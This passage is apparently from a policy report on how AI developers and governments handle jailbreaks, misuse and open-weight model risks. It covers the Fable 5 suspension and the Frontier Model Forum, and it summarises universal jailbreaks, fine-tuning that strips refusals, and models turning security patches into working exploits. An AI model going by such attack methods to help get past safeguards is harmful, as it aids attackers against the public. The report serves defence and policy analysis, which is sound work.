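Databases of AI incidents have a similar problem because they depend on what becomes public. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, records the breach of nine agencies as one event. Like the first news reports, it gives January as the end of the theft, but Gambit's full investigation found that the theft continued until mid-February. A rising number of entries could reflect more attacks, more press interest or more companies willing to admit what happened. Counting entries also gives a failed scam the same weight as the theft of 195 million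 records.

### Misuse that developers can't see

AI companies find misuse by examining activity on their own servers, so they cannot see what someone does with an open-weight model on a private machine. The attackers in Google's November case used locally hosted models alongside commercial ones, so no AI company could have seen the whole operation.

Outsiders often discover such attacks only because the attackers are careless. Fagerland could watch the users of Cairn because they left their control panels open to the internet. Attackers who protect their panels and run their own models are much less likely to appear in reports. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers and underrepresent those who use open-weight models.

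A fall in the number of bans would be hard to interpret, because developers can't see misuse of models that people run on their own machines. If stricter safeguards drove offenders from Claude to such a model, Anthropic would record less misuse even if the number of victims stayed the same. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, which leaves each developer with only part of the evidence.

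## What happens after a weakness is found

After somebody reports a weakness, the developer reproduces the attack to confirm that it works, changes a safeguard to block it, and tests the change. The developer then has to look for related attacks that the change doesn't block.

That search largely determines whether the protection lasts. A flaw in ordinary software is a specific mistake in the code, and correcting the code removes it. A classifier instead learns from examples where to draw the line between harmful and harmless requests. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that no model draws that line perfectly. If a developer adds one jailbreak to the training examples, the classifier will probably catch that jailbreak, but it may still miss an attack that uses the same idea in a different form. When Timm and colleagues built FAR.AI's leaderboard,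 they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks, so they put the underlying ideas into new prompts. Many of these prompts worked on Grok and Gemini.

Developers of closed models run them on their own computers, so a repair takes effect for everyone at once. This gives them an advantage over other software makers, whose patches protect only the people who install them.

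### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the US government about the release several times and officials had not objected. By 11 June, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

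Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it that day to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so within hours. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios.

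On 12 June, the government demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Accounts of that day differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no details of the threat. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or pull the model.

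At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect Amazon's technique. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

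The new classifier stops almost every use of Amazon's technique, and Anthropic says the rare answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help with a cyberattack. The company gives no figure for how often the classifier stops variations on the technique, so it is unclear how long the protection will last. The fix also made the safeguards block harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

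### Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic later reported that all the models it had tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

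Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that all models need to be able to help with them.

Officials worried more about the model than about those particular vulnerabilities. Only the safeguards keep members of the public from using the hacking ability of Mythos 5 through Fable 5. An official told Axios that the administration didn't see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed Mythos's level. If so, even a small gap in the safeguards could matter as a sign of larger ones. A source familiar with the government's thinking also complained that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

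The government had grievances besides the jailbreak. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the administration had approved, and the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

The published evidence favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon's jailbreak could do. Anthropic did most of the testing itself, but Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the threat to check against the results. By September, Anthropic was letting any Fable 5.1 user search source code for vulnerabilities, which was most of what Amazon's technique had unlocked, but it still blocked exploit development.

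The government had better grounds for suspecting other gaps, because AISI's testers also got past some of Fable 5's safeguards that June. This was a reason to keep testing the model, but it doesn't show that suspending it for nearly three weeks, which also cut off cyber defenders, was proportionate.

The case changed how the government and the companies deal with each other. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks, and monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that in late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

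CNAS proposed a permanent procedure for future cases. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on other companies' models, and rate the danger. The government would then match its response to the rating. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic published its detailed comparison with other models 18 days after the directive.

### Repairs with government testers

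OpenAI's work with government testers in 2025 attracted much less attention and led to more repairs. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began attacking the biology safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and UK AISI attacked them again. The teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August.

AISI's work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's engineering, others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and others by retraining parts of its classifiers. Some weaknesses came from how OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation. AISI found these by testing the whole product. Tests of the classifiers alone would probably have missed them, because the material was bypassing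 the classifiers.

OpenAI also tested its monitoring system against the universal jailbreaks that AISI had found. A developer that keeps a collection of known jailbreaks can run it against every later model to check whether old weaknesses have returned. OpenAI did this with its own collection before releasing GPT-6 Astra.

AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a universal jailbreak needed sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings, so OpenAI's monitoring would probably have led to a ban. This is more useful than blocking a dozen known attacks because it also makes new attacks riskier to develop. However, OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the repairs. Bans were also switched off during the tests, so nobody checked whether a ban would come soon enough to stop an attacker.

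A year later, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. This suggests that what OpenAI learned from defending against biological misuse didn't prevent similar weaknesses in cyber, though it doesn't show that the biology repairs had failed. Retesting can also go wrong, as when a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying OpenAI's fix for GPT-5.5.

In July 2025, as part of its work with OpenAI on user security, CAISI began looking for flaws in ChatGPT Agent. It found two that could let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. OpenAI fixed both within one business day of hearing about them. These were partly conventional software flaws, which helps explain why OpenAI fixed them so much faster than jailbreaks, which took months of work.

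CAISI's testers first thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker. They changed their minds after they combined the flaws with another kind of attack and the combination succeeded about half the time. A finding that seems minor can become serious, which is the best argument for the government's caution over Fable 5.

### Does sharing improve other companies' safeguards?

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on others too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set up a way for companies to warn each other. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains that members signed an agreement in March 2025 covering three kinds of information: weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attackers' methods, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Sharing is voluntary and confidential.

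In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test sets for dual-use requests in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum says this supported members' efforts to improve their safeguards, but it gives no measurements and no example of one company fixing a weakness that another had found.

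A record of how long jailbreaks keep working after members share them with each other would be good evidence of whether sharing helps. If it does, a jailbreak that one member reports should soon stop working on other members' models, but last longer on the models of companies that never received the report. The Forum could publish these figures without revealing the jailbreaks.

The public evidence about Google is discouraging. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in Gemini 3.1 Pro 16 months after the agreement, although publicly described defences could have prevented them, according to Timm and colleagues. So lack of information is unlikely to be the main problem. A company also has to pay for the defences and accept that they will block some harmless requests. The result doesn't show that sharing was useless, because Gemini might have been even easier to break without the agreement.

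In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished information sharing from incident response, which means containing a problem and recovering from it. An agreement to share information doesn't oblige a company to act on the warnings it receives.

Amazon's report on Fable 5 is the clearest public example of one company's discovery improving another's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic directly, and Anthropic built the new classifier while the government was keeping the model off the market. This shows that a company can act on an outside report within weeks when it has a strong reason to, but it is weak evidence of what happens to reports without such pressure.

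Sharing could also help companies estimate how many weaknesses they haven't found, since the estimate requires comparing different teams' lists. Suppose two teams test a model independently. One finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, so its 10 are probably about half of all that exist, which implies a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about four undiscovered. The estimate would be too low if both teams relied on the same well-known techniques, because their lists would then overlap more.

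### Rating a jailbreak's severity

Companies and governments also need to agree on which jailbreaks are urgent. In November 2026, the Forum proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the standard way to score the severity of software flaws. The system grades a jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works, and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

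These criteria closely resemble those in the draft scale that Anthropic developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, except that the draft also scores discoverability. Assessors using the draft add up its four scores and convert the total into a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. They may raise the result, for instance if the jailbreak is dangerous when combined with another or cannot be fixed quickly, but they may not lower it.

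A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets level 0, and the assessment stops there. Amazon's jailbreak would probably have ended up at or near that level, since Anthropic found that much weaker models could do the same things. The scale therefore favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure what an attacker has gained from a technique so far, but the government was also worried about what else might get past the safeguards. Assessors could use their discretion to account for that concern, but this would make the rating less objective.

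CNAS suggested a similar scale but usefully added whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long agentic task. AISI's tests of Fable 5 gave very different results at these lengths.

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were judging jailbreaks by separate criteria, and in November the Forum's system was still a proposal. A common scale would make their results easier to compare, but only if someone other than the developer could check the scores.

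### Why some reports go nowhere

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that many people who find jailbreaks have no safe way to report them. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers. The pair found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws.

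In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the report without telling him, but FAR.AI was still finding universal jailbreaks for chemical weapons in Grok nine months later.

Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Even if repairs take as long as Google says, its engineers would benefit from a full description of the attack, and the feedback forms have no place for one.

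Commercial secrecy is an obstacle even when a company welcomes reports. To join OpenAI's or Anthropic's bounty programme for jailbreaks related to biological and other weapons, a researcher has to sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss even repaired jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent. It is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, although such a warning would help protect that model too. The companies also grade the reports themselves, so they can avoid embarrassment by giving a low grade.

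Researchers also face legal risks. Trying to get harmful answers from a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and the promises that protect people who report ordinary security flaws may not cover jailbreaks. Companies face legal risks too, because a written record that they knew about a danger could help someone sue them later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this encourages companies to leave reports unanswered. That is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence that any company has ignored a report for this reason.

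Secrecy helps because a jailbreak published before it is fixed gives attackers a ready-made tool. Software researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months while the maker fixed it, then published. This works less well for jailbreaks because a variation may still get past the repaired model, and other companies may not have fixed their own models. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so publication had helped attackers without leading to a repair.

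Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise in which researchers would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their findings in general terms once the weakness is fixed or a deadline passes. They could also tell governments and other affected companies. Anthropic's newer reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 already works much like this. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports, but anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic, and report it to other companies.

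Anthropic's biology programme remains closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure on the company over Fable 5's cyber safeguards. There is also a case for treating biology differently, because nobody can patch human vulnerability to a pathogen the way a software maker can patch a disclosed flaw. That justifies keeping dangerous answers secret indefinitely, but not stopping a researcher from telling another developer that its safeguards have failed.

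In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a common standard, and notify every affected company at once. It would also publish how long each developer took to fix each weakness, which would provide much of the missing evidence on whether sharing works. CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the United States, has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, but it depends on developers choosing to respond.

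Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could get its founders to use the same severity ratings and repair deadlines, but it would have no authority over developers that don't join.

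## Models with open weights or weak safeguards

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run their own copies, and the developer's later fixes take effect only if those people install them. Limits on misuse then have to be built into the weights or come from the delay before open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones. Most estimates from 2026 put that delay at three to seven months.

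### What a downloaded copy leaves behind

Most of a closed model's safeguards are separate programs or company procedures. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately can leave out the classifiers, and has no account that a company could monitor or ban. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, notes that the developer can't withdraw the model, because other people can keep copying it.

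Refusal training is built into a model's weights, but anyone who has the weights can change them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by the University of Oxford, the research group EleutherAI and AISI, reports that existing protections have rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of further training designed to undo them. A step is one small adjustment to the weights, and training a model from scratch takes many thousands. Only one person has to do this, because others can then download the altered copy, which works like a universal jailbreak that the developer can never block.

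An attacker often wouldn't need to remove a model's safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai on 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten exploit development tasks that weren't framed as openly malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than US models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave it.

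Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple attacks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their result fits what CAISI and SaferAI found in the previous version.

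Closed models with weak safeguards, such as Grok 4.5, can be nearly as easy to misuse as open-weight models. Their developers can at least improve the safeguards later and ban users they catch misusing the model.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

AISI's December 2025 trends report put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, using other organisations' data. Researchers usually estimate this gap by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The research group Epoch AI uses its own indexes, which combine many benchmarks, and lists the results in *Open-weight models*. The table adds CAISI's comparisons and AISI's cyber tests, including those in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos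 5* (2026).

| Date of estimate | Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | Average | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |
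| Most of 2025 | AISI | Cyber | Several | 6–10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | AISI | Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The general lag has not shrunk steadily. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026.

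The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. If each new open-weight leader arrived two months behind and kept its place for four months, the lag would rise from two months to six and average four. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

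Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which may explain part of the difference. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern. On GPQA, a public science test, it scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5.

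The estimates differ on whether open-weight models are further behind the frontier in cybersecurity than they are in general. Epoch AI's figures suggest that they are, while CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. The type of task may explain some of the difference. In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks, but on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long task going.

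A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability, because closed models improved so quickly in spring 2026. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. TechInformed reported that the leading US models completed an average of 28.5 steps on The Last Ones, while Kimi K3 completed 17 and GLM-5.2 completed 11.

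Even so, the agencies judged Kimi K3 "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial access. An attacker with a poorly defended target needs only a model good enough for that target, however much better the best closed model is.

The evidence on biology is thinner. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on biology tasks. CAISI tested how often GLM-5.2 answered biology questions, but not whether the answers were accurate. A lag in months is also less informative in biology, where scores have barely changed between some of the best closed models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol got almost the same score on SecureBio's pathogen test, so an open-weight model that matched Astra could count as up to date or two months behind.

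Most people can't run the largest open-weight models at home. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more memory than a home computer has. An attacker can rent servers instead, but that costs money and leaves records. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year. The delay is therefore probably longer than the table suggests for someone who wants to keep everything on a private machine.

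### Removing dangerous material from training data

Because people can remove refusals so easily, researchers have tried to control what a model learns. A developer can filter documents on a dangerous subject out of the training data before training the model. Someone who then removes the model's refusals should find that it knows little about that subject. To restore the knowledge, an attacker has to collect suitable material and train the model on it, which takes much more work than removing refusals.

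*Deep Ignorance* tested this approach on language models with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained some of them from scratch on data without text that could help with biological weapons. *Deep Ignorance* reports that these models showed no measurable loss of ability in unrelated subjects and withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the excluded kind of text, hundreds of times as many steps as earlier protections survived.

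Stephen Casper, a co-author, said in a statement from the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". This is too strong. Filtering keeps the model from recalling dangerous information, but the model could still use that information if someone put it in the prompt or the model found it with a search tool. Filtering gives the most protection when the information is hard to find, and the least against an expert who already has the right papers and wants help applying them.

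Anthropic ran a similar experiment on a wider range of weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find harmful material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch without it. The models kept their useful abilities, and their advantage over guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33%. Hypothetically, if guessing earned 25% and an unfiltered model scored 55%, the filtered model would still score 45%.

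Both experiments used small research models, so they can't rule out that a much larger model could work out more of the missing knowledge from what remains. Filtering is also slow to update. A developer that discovers a new danger can retrain a classifier in days or weeks, but filtering the subject out of the original training data means training the whole model again.

The approach works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave much of the specialised literature on dangerous pathogens out of the training data without making the model worse at most of what customers want. Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which is one of the main things customers pay for, so a model can get better at writing exploits by getting better at writing software.

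### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model, in October 2026. It removed cyberattack material from the model's training before publishing the weights, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Kimi K3 had scored 33% on the same test.

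The removal doubled K3.1 Pro's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still scored 48 points higher than Kimi K3, compared with 57.5 points without the removal, so it kept about five-sixths of the improvement. An attacker who can try again may lose even less. If attempts were independent, a model with an 81% success rate would succeed at least once in two tries 96% of the time, though in practice a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again.

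Part of the explanation may be that Moonshot removed the material late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains an existing model to do particular kinds of work. Removing material from that stage leaves what Kimi K3 had already learned, whereas the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* happened before the models learned anything. Moonshot also trained K3.1 Pro on hundreds of other kinds of work, including long coding tasks, and some of the skill it gained probably carried over to hacking.

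Maier considers Moonshot's account unusually frank for a product launch, but notes that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out. AISI then tested K3.1 Pro on three new cyber ranges with stronger security than its older ones. It reported in December that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do about as well as Claude Mythos 5. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

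Less than five months after the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5, anyone could download a model that performed comparably on these ranges, even though its developer had deliberately weakened it. This shows that keeping Mythos 5 behind safeguards and identity checks gave months rather than years of protection, although the two models may not be equal at everything an attacker might want.

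### Biological tools and agents that can rebuild them

Biologists also use specialised AI models that learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. These models can help predict what a protein does or design a new one. Developers of some open-weight models, such as the DNA model Evo 2, have left data from dangerous pathogens out of training.

In October 2026, AISI published *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, which found that filtering the pretraining data of protein models reduced the unwanted ability without much damage to their other abilities. But the protection did not necessarily last when someone trained the model further.

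Earlier work on DNA models had raised the same concern. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes a project that developed a test for it. Scale AI, which took part, says that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculations, and that common techniques can recover it. This is possibly because related organisms share much of their biology, so a model may learn much about an excluded group from the organisms that remain in its training data. The effects of filtering may therefore last longer in language models than in biological ones, though the studies used different models and attacks.

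A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the weights private and giving access only to vetted researchers. But scientists normally publish papers that explain how their tools work, and a capable coding agent might use a paper to build a copy. AISI tested this too, in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* AISI gave leading agents limited information about published tools and examined what the agents' ability to re-create those tools means for access controls.

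The concern is realistic, since the biological models that GPT-6 Astra rebuilt in OpenAI's tests reached 83% of the originals' published performance. Whether 83% is good enough depends on the tool and its purpose. The result doesn't show that Astra could rebuild the most dangerous tools, whose developers may withhold data or important details.

In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain that coding agents may connect two risks that biosecurity experts used to separate. Chatbots could help novices by making expert knowledge easier to use, while biological models could help experts do things that nobody could do before. A coding agent may connect these risks by helping someone without the necessary programming skill build or modify a specialised tool. It could also do the further training that undoes the filtering of a model's training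 data.

Safeguards on an AI agent may not catch an attempt to rebuild a tool from a paper, because much of the work looks like ordinary machine learning. An attacker could also use an open-weight agent, which has no outside monitoring. In Moonshot AI's tests, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding, while GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%. The test doesn't cover biology, but the result makes it unlikely that only closed models will be able to rebuild tools from papers.

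Limiting access still helps somewhat. To copy a model, an agent needs computing power and suitable training data as well as a description of the method, so developers and journals can make copying harder by restricting the most sensitive data. The user also has to judge whether the copy's predictions are right, then do the laboratory work.

### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release argue that it helps defenders. A volunteer who maintains free software can use an open-weight model to look for flaws without waiting for a company's approval, and a hospital can run one without sending confidential data to anyone. Users also can't suddenly lose access because of a decision by a developer or government, as they did with Fable 5. Fasano and colleagues criticise the release of GLM-5.3 but accept that its abilities can also benefit defenders.

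Researchers need open weights too, because some safety research is impossible without access to a model's parameters. This includes part of AISI's work on understanding what happens inside models. *Deep Ignorance* released its models so that others could test the filtering.

Open-weight models also put pressure on prices and give more people control over the technology. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much. It also describes uses that large companies had little commercial reason to support, such as speech models for the Māori language and an app that diagnoses cassava disease without an internet connection.

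Low prices help attackers as well. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though it did not get as far in the attack.

Many of the benefits of openness don't require a model that can break into corporate networks. The cassava model, for example, fits on a phone. The argument for openness is therefore strongest for small or specialised models, and the serious disagreement is about a few of the most capable ones. For those, the defensive argument matters most, because defenders need a strong model for the same reason attackers do.

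Both sides broadly agree that a release should be judged by how much risk it adds to what already exists. Supporters of open weights can point out that criminals have misused closed models on a large scale. In the cases Anthropic reported, attackers stole keys to use Claude when they could have downloaded other models for free, which suggests that they found open-weight models less useful or less convenient. But Anthropic can see only the attackers who used Claude, and its cases end in August 2026, the month GLM-5.3 came out.

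Critics have since gained stronger evidence. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, Epoch AI, 2026) describes experiments with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox's security fixes before all users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to produce working exploits for six recent releases, at about $1,000 each. An attacker could have used the exploits to read files and steal passwords from people who had not yet received the update.

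The experiment shows that an unmonitored model can now do valuable offensive work cheaply. It doesn't directly measure added risk, because the researchers attacked no real users and didn't compare the results with what skilled hackers could do in the same time without the model. A jailbroken closed model might have done as well, but with an open-weight model the attacker wouldn't have needed a jailbreak, and no company could have noticed the work or banned the account.

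Mozilla could reduce this risk by getting updates to users sooner after it publishes the code. Supporters of openness can fairly say that the research helped by exposing a weakness that attackers would eventually have exploited with closed models too. Critics can reply that many organisations can't install patches that quickly, and that after a frontier model is released, they have only until open-weight models catch up.

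The evidence of added risk is weaker for biology. Active Site's trial found at most a modest benefit from the closed models of mid-2025, and a novice with an open-weight model would still face the same laboratory work. Trained biologists might gain more. Critics could argue that waiting for proof of harm would be a poor policy because the result could be an epidemic.

Each developer has a reason to be cautious about releasing a model's weights, because it can publish them later but can't take them back once they are public. But one company's restraint achieves little if another releases a similar model soon afterwards. When Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, Z.ai had already released GLM-5.3, which gave attackers a capable alternative. Withholding K3.1 Pro's weights altogether would have protected more people, because it was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's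 new ranges. That protection would have lasted only until another developer released a model that could do the same.

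## Risk calculations and expert forecasts

A safeguard on one model can delay an attacker, but how much the delay reduces risk depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how long they would keep trying and what other models they could use. Some researchers have calculated the risk from these factors, while others have asked experts to estimate it directly.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

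A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that, with safeguards, the model's expected added harm stays below a fixed threshold, such as a number of deaths per year.

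The developer first measures how much effort an attacker would need. Specialists write a set of harmful requests representing what an attacker would need to ask. Red-teamers try to get useful answers, and the developer records how many requests each has completed over time. Real bans would interrupt this work, so the developer instead tells red-teamers when they would have been banned. It then adds a separate team's estimate of the time needed to get a new account.

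The resulting curve, E(*r*), shows the total time an attacker needs to get *r* requests past the safeguards. The curve keeps rising if every request needs its own jailbreak. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker spends nearly all the time on the first request, so the curve is almost flat after that.

To convert this curve into a risk, specialists also estimate:

- how many people attempt the crime each year
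- how long they are willing to spend on it
- how much damage a success would cause
- how many requests a day an attacker would make (*Q*)
- the chance of success after a given time, both without the model and with an unguarded version of it

An attacker with an unguarded model takes *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. Safeguards lengthen the project but don't change what the attacker learns, so the chance of success is the same after a longer time:

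chance with safeguards after (*r*/*Q* + E(*r*)) days = chance without safeguards after *r*/*Q* days

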